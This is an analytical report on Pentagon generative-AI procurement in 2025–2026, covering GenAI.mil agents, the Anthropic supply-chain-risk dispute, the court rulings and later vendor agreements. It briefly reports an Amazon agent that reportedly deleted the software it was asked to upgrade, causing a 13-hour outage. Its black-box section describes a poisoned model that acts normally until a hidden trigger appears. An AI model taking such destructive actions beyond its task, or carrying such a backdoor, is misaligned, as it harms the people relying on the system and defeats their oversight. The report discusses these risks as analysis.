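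The API is harder to explain. Schaeffer wrote in the spring that GenAI.mil had recently released one, but that frequent connection failures frustrated some users. The official may not have had access to it, or may have tried it and given up. The Pentagon could also have withdrawn it.

Schaeffer also found simpler faults. The site could not produce a downloadable spreadsheet, often failed when asked for a formatted document, and did not remember earlier conversations. He thought the missing memory might be a security measure, but security requirements would not explain the formatting failures.

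### What changed after the spring

The Pentagon mostly added products. In late June, the CDAO retired GAMECHANGER, its older tool for searching defence policies, and moved that job to GenAI.mil. ChatGPT Mil followed in August with projects that keep related files and conversations together, a search function with citations, and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions and documents that are much like Schaeffer's agents. Grok arrived with a choice of fast or more careful reasoning and with reusable "playbooks". None of these additions would have given the official in Vincent's article an agent that could work through an inbox.

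GenAI.mil was also slow to reach classified networks. Hegseth had wanted it at every classification level, but in May Mapes still described this as a plan, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Pentagon bought models for those networks through separate agreements.

The site had grown to 1.7 million users by early July, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. In September, Graham reported more than two million users in a single week, about two-thirds of everyone with access.

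These numbers are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because staff were under pressure to use the site. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Another official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had first run it through AI. The Department had also lost many experienced people through a resignation programme, and the war with Iran had given those who stayed more work. One short-handed team used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress and told Glassman it was their best in five years.

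Hegseth had also decided that future funding for AI projects would depend mainly on measurements of use and "mission impact". Use is much easier to count than impact. Glassman doubted that anyone would find "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. An office that wants to keep its funding has a reason to build agents even if it doesn't need them.

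One user at Navy Recruiting Command used the tools to build a personnel database in three months, a job that would otherwise have taken several years, according to Nextgov. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used them to cut the time for drafting contract requirements from weeks to hours. The Pentagon chose these examples, so they show what the tools can do in favorable cases.

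Some staff had disliked the launch for reasons that had little to do with the models' capabilities. One defence official told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that the site looked like a set of separate commercial products that the Department would lock itself into. Others found the instruction to treat AI as a daily "teammate" too vague. They were asking for better integration and clearer guidance, which is different from asking for a more cautious model.

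### The one-dollar deals for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies had received a similar range of products a few months earlier. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration announced bulk deals for ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude at $1 per agency, Gemini for Government at 47 cents and Grok at 42 cents. OpenAI's offer lasted a year and xAI's 18 months.

A purchase at these prices is almost no evidence of what an agency prefers, because the agency paid less than the price of a coffee. The developers were effectively giving their products away, presumably to win users who would pay full price later. An agency could also accept all four offers, so it did not have to rank them.

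In these deals, each developer supplied a standard product for businesses or governments, and none advertised a version with less reinforcement learning. xAI's offer included Grok 4 Fast less than a week after its public release, so civilian buyers could contract for a model well within 30 days of its release even before Hegseth wrote his rule. Each agency still had to approve the software before its staff could use it.

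Google's April 2026 update made Gemini 3.1 Pro available to everyone with Gemini for Government, both in civilian agencies and on GenAI.mil. If the Pentagon had held the model back because military work is more dangerous, civilian staff should have received it earlier.

### Caution or slow approval

Almost everything officials said about the weaker tools suggests that they wanted better ones. Hegseth complained about old models. Emil Michael told Vincent that relying on a single developer had been a mistake because that developer might fall behind the frontier and leave troops with a worse model. When ChatGPT Mil missed its July date, officials cited computing power and security checks. Grok took more than seven months to arrive even though Hegseth had personally announced it, so even strong political support could not get a model through quickly.

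The order in which the tools arrived also suggests that the Pentagon was not being cautious about agents. It opened Agent Designer to all three million staff almost six months before it had a second developer's chatbot to offer. A buyer worried about agents would probably have introduced plain chatbots from several developers first and added agents after gaining some experience. The choice of Terra over Sol seems to reflect price rather than caution, since OpenAI sells Terra as the cheaper model and the Pentagon was buying for millions of people.

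The barrier between GenAI.mil's agents and other government systems is the limit most likely to reflect deliberate caution, because it stops the agents from damaging those systems. An official told Breaking Defense that the site's security approval came with "clear operational boundaries" for agents. The article's example of what can happen without them is an Amazon agent called Kiro, which was asked to upgrade a piece of software and reportedly deleted all of it to start again, leaving the service down for 13 hours.

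Officials may have drawn the boundary because they worried about what agents might do, to protect sensitive data, or because nobody had yet built the connections, but they have not said which. If they were worried about agents, the Pentagon accepted a less agentic setting for a time while leaving the model as capable and as heavily trained with RL as before. The official who wanted an agent in the inbox said there was "a vision to get there", which suggests at least some people in the Department regarded the limit as temporary.

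The CDAO was planning to go further in combat, where the argument for caution is strongest. Its Agent Network project is meant to put agents into command systems such as Maven, which Palantir built. The CDAO started the project with Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for any war with China, and planned to build a framework first and deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". Such an agent might only propose targets for an officer to approve, but the CDAO's description is too short to show how much it could do alone. Still, the office chose targeting as one of the first military jobs for its agents, when it could have started with work where mistakes do less harm.

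## The exclusion of Anthropic

While the CDAO was planning agents for targeting, the Pentagon was arguing with Anthropic over whether Claude could run weapons that kill without a person's approval. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for this or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems. Two courts have since ruled on his decision under different laws, one in favor of Anthropic and the other in favor of the Pentagon.

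Anthropic asked for caution in how the Pentagon used its frontier model, partly because it thought the model was too unreliable to kill without human involvement. The Pentagon valued the model and was not looking for a more cautious one, but it gave the model up rather than let a supplier decide how cautious to be.

### The two restrictions

The talks began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon was considering adding Claude to GenAI.mil. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that would let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered similar wording for all AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

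Both restrictions had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, including when the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and signed the July 2025 agreement. The court found no record of any official raising a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public in early 2026.

Between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. A fully autonomous weapon would select a target, decide whether it met the conditions for an attack, and fire, without anyone approving any step. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to do this, given how grave a mistake could be.

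His objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. Anthropic believed that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy more phone-location records than its staff could read, and a model could use them to trace each person's movements. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

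In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. But Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Making Claude more reliable might therefore have resolved the dispute over autonomous weapons but not the one over surveillance.

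The court's order doesn't include figures for how often Claude fails at such tasks, but the best models get one question in twenty wrong on ARMOR, the test of military law and doctrine, which makes Amodei's claim plausible. Answering questions is different from identifying targets, and some soldiers would do worse on the test, but few commanders would accept a weapon that misjudged one target in twenty.

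### Why the Pentagon refused

Pentagon officials argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Their objection had little to do with whether Claude was ready to choose targets alone. The Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in either of the two uses, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

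Even if the Pentagon didn't want to use Claude in these ways, agreeing not to could have caused it problems. The boundary of "autonomous" is hard to draw. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in two minutes has approved them in some sense, but under a usage policy the supplier could dispute whether that was enough. A company that insists on two limits may also insist on a third later. At a court hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

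Michael said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it ever needed an exception to one of the restrictions. He objected that a ship's crew under attack from a swarm of drones could not wait for such a call. The District Court interpreted Anthropic's statement as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

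Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on, because this creates "operational uncertainty".

His argument works well against limits that a supplier can reinterpret or relax during a crisis. It is weaker against a fixed limit that both sides wrote down beforehand, because commanders can plan to use a different tool. The Pentagon could reply that it buys for wars it cannot foresee and doesn't want to discover during one that it has agreed not to use a tool it needs.

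### The February ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24, 2026. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not describe Anthropic's models as unsafe or insecure.

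He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

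The two threats contradict each other as judgments about Claude, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential to them. They make more sense as bargaining, since both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. The threat to compel supply is good evidence that Hegseth wanted the model, because forcing Anthropic to deliver it would have been pointless if the Pentagon did not value it or thought the company would sabotage it.

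Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had repeatedly offered in his emails to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

### The orders and the designations

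President Donald Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months. Shortly afterwards, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the supply-chain designation. He also told every company that does business with the US military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence.

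Civilian agencies obeyed within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP", and the Treasury ended all use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose Livermore laboratory had been using Claude, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. These actions do not show what the agencies thought of the model. According to the District Court, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over its restrictions.

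On Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth posted the announcement, Michael completed a four-page memorandum that became the government's entire written case. He wrote that Anthropic had begun as a "potentially manageable" problem and had become an "unacceptable national security threat" by insisting on its terms, seeking a role in approving operations and criticising the Pentagon in the press. Hegseth signed the designations the next day. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

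On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation the same day. Michael had called the company hostile two days earlier, so either he did not believe it or he thought signing a contract would fix the problem. In either case, he seems to have cared much more about the terms than about any danger hidden in the model.

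Anthropic expected the measures to cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and to reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. On March 9, it sued in California and in Washington, D.C.

### The two laws

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed the earlier one, now Section 3252 of Title 10, after a foreign intelligence service got malware into the Pentagon's classified networks on a USB drive, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The later one, Section 4713 of Title 41, is from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The laws look similar, but they define a supply-chain risk differently, and the differences helped produce opposite results.

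| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | National-security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
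| Court that ruled | District Court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the most obvious such measure is to stop buying the product.

### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She wrote that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

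She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His letters to congressional committees did not discuss such measures, although the law required them to. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from its intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

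Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She cited the language of the two posts, their timing a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's complaints about the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble and the private emails had stayed respectful. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

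Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. Her ruling addressed the punishment and did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that the ban had no basis in statute.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil-rights cases, reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during the war with Iran. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk"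 Designation* (2026) shows that the judges also traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal.

The same D.C. Circuit judges ruled for the Pentagon in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed the kind of risk the 2018 law covers.

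Katsas relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Lin had emphasised that the usage policy was only a contract, but Katsas looked at the restrictions built in through training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A model with that training could decline a surveillance task on a network that Anthropic cannot reach. Both judges were describing real features of the product,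 but a buyer who worries about refusals in the middle of an operation has reason to care more about the training.

Michael's evidence that the restrictions had caused trouble is weaker. The best-documented refusals, those at the CDC, came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked another software supplier about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael himself wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. Any remaining doubt was about what Anthropic might object to in the future.

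The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that had succeeded in California. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice in urgent national-security cases, and the judges found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

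The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because one statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, which is far broader than the other's "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin and the D.C. Circuit considered the same few days but disagreed about whether the government was punishing criticism or enforcing a contract term. Lin had more government actions to consider, since her case included the president's post and the ban on commercial activity, neither of which looks much like ordinary contracting.

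#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Clearinghouse describes her dissent as an argument about the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to its summary, she argued that Anthropic "did" meet the definition, but that would be a strange reason to vote against the designation, so the word "not" is probably missing. If so, she agreed with Lin's basic point, though under a broader law, that a dispute over terms is not the kind of danger Congress had in mind.

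#### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements about the law point to different threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant few requests for rehearing.

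The government had meanwhile appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon may use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling removes the wider ban, so civilian agencies can use Claude again.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon could make a similar case against any other frontier developer after a falling-out, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling stretches the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

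Developers of deliberately cautious AI have particular reason to worry about exclusion, because their products would have more built-in limits than Claude. They could reduce this risk by letting the buyer set the limits. For example, a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions under the Pentagon's own rules would give the supplier no veto.

### The black-box argument

Nobody can predict everything a frontier model will do by reading its parameters. Government lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At the May hearing in Washington, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Katsas said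 that even setting aside the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, there was still the concern that "the model is unpredictable".

The government had changed its account of the danger by then. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and he repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government never rebutted this evidence, and Michael's next declaration, a week later, omitted the warning. From then on, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude.

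A poisoned model would behave normally until a prompt contained a hidden trigger, such as the name of a country. The worry is technically sound, because the Pentagon's tests of a new Claude model can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and might never include the trigger. Lin pointed out that the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The Pentagon could keep using an already tested version for as long as it liked, although Hegseth's 30-day rule works against that precaution.

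The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. OpenAI, Google or xAI could poison an update as easily as Anthropic could. Since unpredictability was a concern with all of their models, it could not explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept buying from the others.

The remaining argument was about trust, and the government's case is more coherent when it combines distrust of the supplier with the inability to inspect the product. A buyer that cannot inspect a product has to rely on the supplier's good faith, and should stop using the product if it no longer believes in that good faith. People reason the same way about mechanics and surgeons. But the evidence for distrust was weak in this case. Anthropic had stated its objections openly for months and offered to help with its own replacement, which a saboteur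 would be unlikely to do. The government could not point to any attempt at interference, and its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had reported nothing malicious.

The limits of the Section 3252 designation also fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. A poisoned model could do a lot of damage there by inserting a flaw into the code. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could forbid such use separately, so the gap may have come from the wording of the law. But officials who expected poisoned code would have wanted to close that gap quickly.

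Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had used the designation because it had to act fast. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that did not trust the model could simply stop doing business with the company. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the decisions of the president and Hegseth, who had both allowed up to six more months of use. The Pentagon kept using Claude during a war because it could not replace it immediately. Keeping it in use would have been reckless if officials had thought the model might act against them.

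The government's lawyers told a federal court that frontier models are too opaque to evaluate like ordinary equipment, which is close to what Bengio and other critics have argued. A buyer who acted on that view would ask for models that are easier to inspect, pay for independent checks on their behavior, or keep all frontier models away from the most dangerous work. The Pentagon instead removed Anthropic's models and kept buying other companies' models, which are also opaque.

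### How the Pentagon ranked its priorities

The Pentagon put control over the terms ahead of keeping Claude, but the dispute gives no sign that Hegseth was willing to go without a frontier model. He thought he had other suppliers, so he may have expected to lose little by dropping Claude. His threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that if he had believed no other model could do the work, he would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude before accepting a weaker one.

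The exclusion says less about how much the Pentagon values reliability. The District Court's order does not record any official claiming that Claude could handle autonomous killing safely. Hegseth found the concern understandable, and Parnell denied any interest in the use. The Pentagon may well have shared Amodei's doubts and planned to keep people in control of weapons through its own rules. Because it refused to let a supplier write that precaution into a contract, outsiders could not tell whether it preferred reliability or control. They would need to see what the Pentagon demands of its own autonomous weapons, such as a maximum error rate.

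Politics makes the episode harder to interpret. If Lin is right about the motive, it mostly shows how the Trump administration treats a company that criticises it, and another government might have kept the restrictions or ended the contract quietly. Michael's continued bargaining after the designation fits Lin's view, as do the government's talks with Anthropic in April about using its newer model, Mythos. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the "any lawful use" clause was a real requirement for any supplier. The judges' backgrounds do not settle which is right. President Biden appointed Lin, Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

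The Pentagon's view of a company's limits on the use of force appears to depend on who is in charge. It used Claude under the same two restrictions through the end of the Biden administration and the first year of Trump's, and it signed a new agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 while those restrictions were in force. Several former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though they no longer buy for the Pentagon, and supporting a company in a legal dispute does not mean endorsing its limits.

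## The May 2026 agreements and the replacement of Claude

When Hegseth ordered Claude's removal in February 2026, the Pentagon had no other frontier model ready on its classified networks. By early March it had signed agreements with OpenAI and xAI, and on May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies. In September it said it had moved about 90 percent of the classified work off Claude. Many staff thought Claude was better than the alternatives, so the Pentagon may have accepted weaker models for a time to get suppliers that agreed to its terms. Officials did not present the replacements as more cautious than Claude. They wanted several models so that troops would not be stuck with one that had fallen behind.

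### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI had stayed off the Pentagon's classified networks because, by its own account, its safeguards were not ready. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it began negotiating on Wednesday, February 25, and signed that Friday, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", The Intercept reports.

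The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", much the same wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two were close to Anthropic's two restrictions.

To enforce these limits, OpenAI relies heavily on keeping its models in the cloud, behind safety software that it controls. It does not install them on "edge devices", computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a distant data centre, so OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. But a drone with a working link could receive a target chosen by a model in the cloud. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought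 the distinction between cloud and edge made no difference, because a model used this way would run in the cloud anyway.

The contract's limit on weapons depends on the Pentagon's rules. It forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon decided a weapon did not need human control, this clause would not require it either. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limit. According to Mowshowitz, almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected that reading. He thought OpenAI's argument was stronger for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date, but he did not expect the directive to be much of an obstacle in practice.

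According to the same clause, the directive requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" under realistic conditions before an autonomous system is deployed. This is the closest thing to a reliability requirement in the contract text OpenAI has published. However, the Pentagon had imposed the rule on itself three years earlier, and the published clause sets no limit on how often a system may fail.

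#### The surveillance amendment

Critics soon pointed out that much surveillance is lawful. On March 2, OpenAI announced additional language that forbids deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

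In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, described how a determined Pentagon lawyer might get around the new text. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the contract mentions, defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications with a device. The lawyer could therefore argue that searching purchased location records is only data analysis. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single query about who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York might count as neither. Carson still considered the amendment an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, because current law lets intelligence agencies search commercial databases about Americans.

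The amendment is surprising because, according to Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon had insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Either the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had denied Anthropic a few days earlier, or its lawyers read the new wording as narrowly as Carson feared.

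#### Why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's filters

OpenAI's safety software is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. When the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September, it cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's filters, which the company can update itself, could cause the same problem.

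Mowshowitz thinks the deal depended mostly on trust. In his view, OpenAI trusted the Pentagon to decide what was lawful, and expected it to respect the software's refusals as long as OpenAI did not tell the Pentagon what to do. The published text does not specify whether the Pentagon must respect those refusals. If Mowshowitz is right, the Pentagon can tolerate a model with built-in limits, at least from a supplier that does not claim authority over Pentagon decisions. That would benefit developers of cautious AI, although nobody outside the Pentagon knows how it would react if the software blocked something important.

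Some people at OpenAI disliked the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned on March 7. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to send engineers to help military staff use its models. A contract document obtained by The Intercept allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. They could notice misuse that a filter misses, but their job is also to make the product work.

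Much less is public about xAI's agreement. xAI had signed by early March, when neither its model nor OpenAI's was ready for the classified networks. In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a report in The Information cited in the Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

### What Claude did in Maven and in the 2026 operations

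Claude's best-known military use was in Maven, Palantir's software for combining military data and helping officers find and choose targets. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that Claude turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence and could not "pull a trigger". However, a summary can strongly influence what an officer decides to strike. For example, if Claude condensed 300 reports about a building and left out the one that said a clinic had moved in, the officer who approved the attack might never learn about it.

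The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept, which cites that report, also describes a US airstrike on the first day of the war that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike. His answer is plausible, since Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, but it does not settle whether Claude had any part in the strike.

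Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic had no problem with the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid was probably the overseas operation that led to questions about Claude's terms and later came up in court.

A Reuters report carried by WDEZ says the armed forces also use AI to plan operations, handle classified material and analyse information. They kept using Claude in the Iran conflict after blacklisting its maker, which one expert told Reuters was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool. Their continued use of Claude is good evidence that commanders found it useful, but weaker evidence that they thought it reliable, because they had no replacement ready.

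### The agreements of May 1

The Pentagon's first announcement, on the morning of May 1, named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. SpaceX had absorbed xAI by then (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), so it was presumably included to supply Grok.

Oracle joined later the same day. The office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer announced the addition on X within hours of the first release, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) reproduces the seven names from the original statement, while the War Department's amended release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight.

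The eight companies agreed to deploy their AI "for lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, those above secret. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included at least partly for their cloud services, which can run other developers' models.

At the time of the announcement, some companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it would pay. It said the AI would help troops combine data, understand a situation and make decisions, which could describe almost any use of a language model.

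#### Faster security approval

Newer AI suppliers said the military had cut the time needed to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months, Reuters reported in ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's vetting had taken 18 months, which matches the older figure. The claim of less than three months comes from companies that wanted to look ready for business, and the official release gives no approval times.

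The change did not help every supplier, as ChatGPT still took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified data. If the suppliers are right, much of the old delay was avoidable, and the Pentagon removed it once it urgently needed to replace Claude. Neither the suppliers nor the Pentagon explained how. Officials might have assigned more people to the reviews, started them earlier or dropped some of the tests. Dropping tests would be worrying because the software helps choose targets.

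Small defence companies also saw urgency among their customers. The chief executive of Smack Technologies, a startup with 19 employees, said in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) that military customers had been requesting demonstrations and asking how to "move faster". Second Front, which helps software companies meet the Pentagon's security requirements, reported a "massive increase in demand" from the government and its own customers. Both companies were promoting their businesses, but neither described a customer who wanted slower or more restricted AI after the experience with Claude.

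### Why NVIDIA and Reflection were included

NVIDIA is best known for its chips but also publishes open-weight models. It has invested in Reflection, a startup that develops such models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC on May 1 that open source was "a new effort here at the department" and that he had gathered different kinds of suppliers to secure "diversity of supply", Breaking Defense reported. Some contractors had already been adapting Meta's Llama for military use since 2024.

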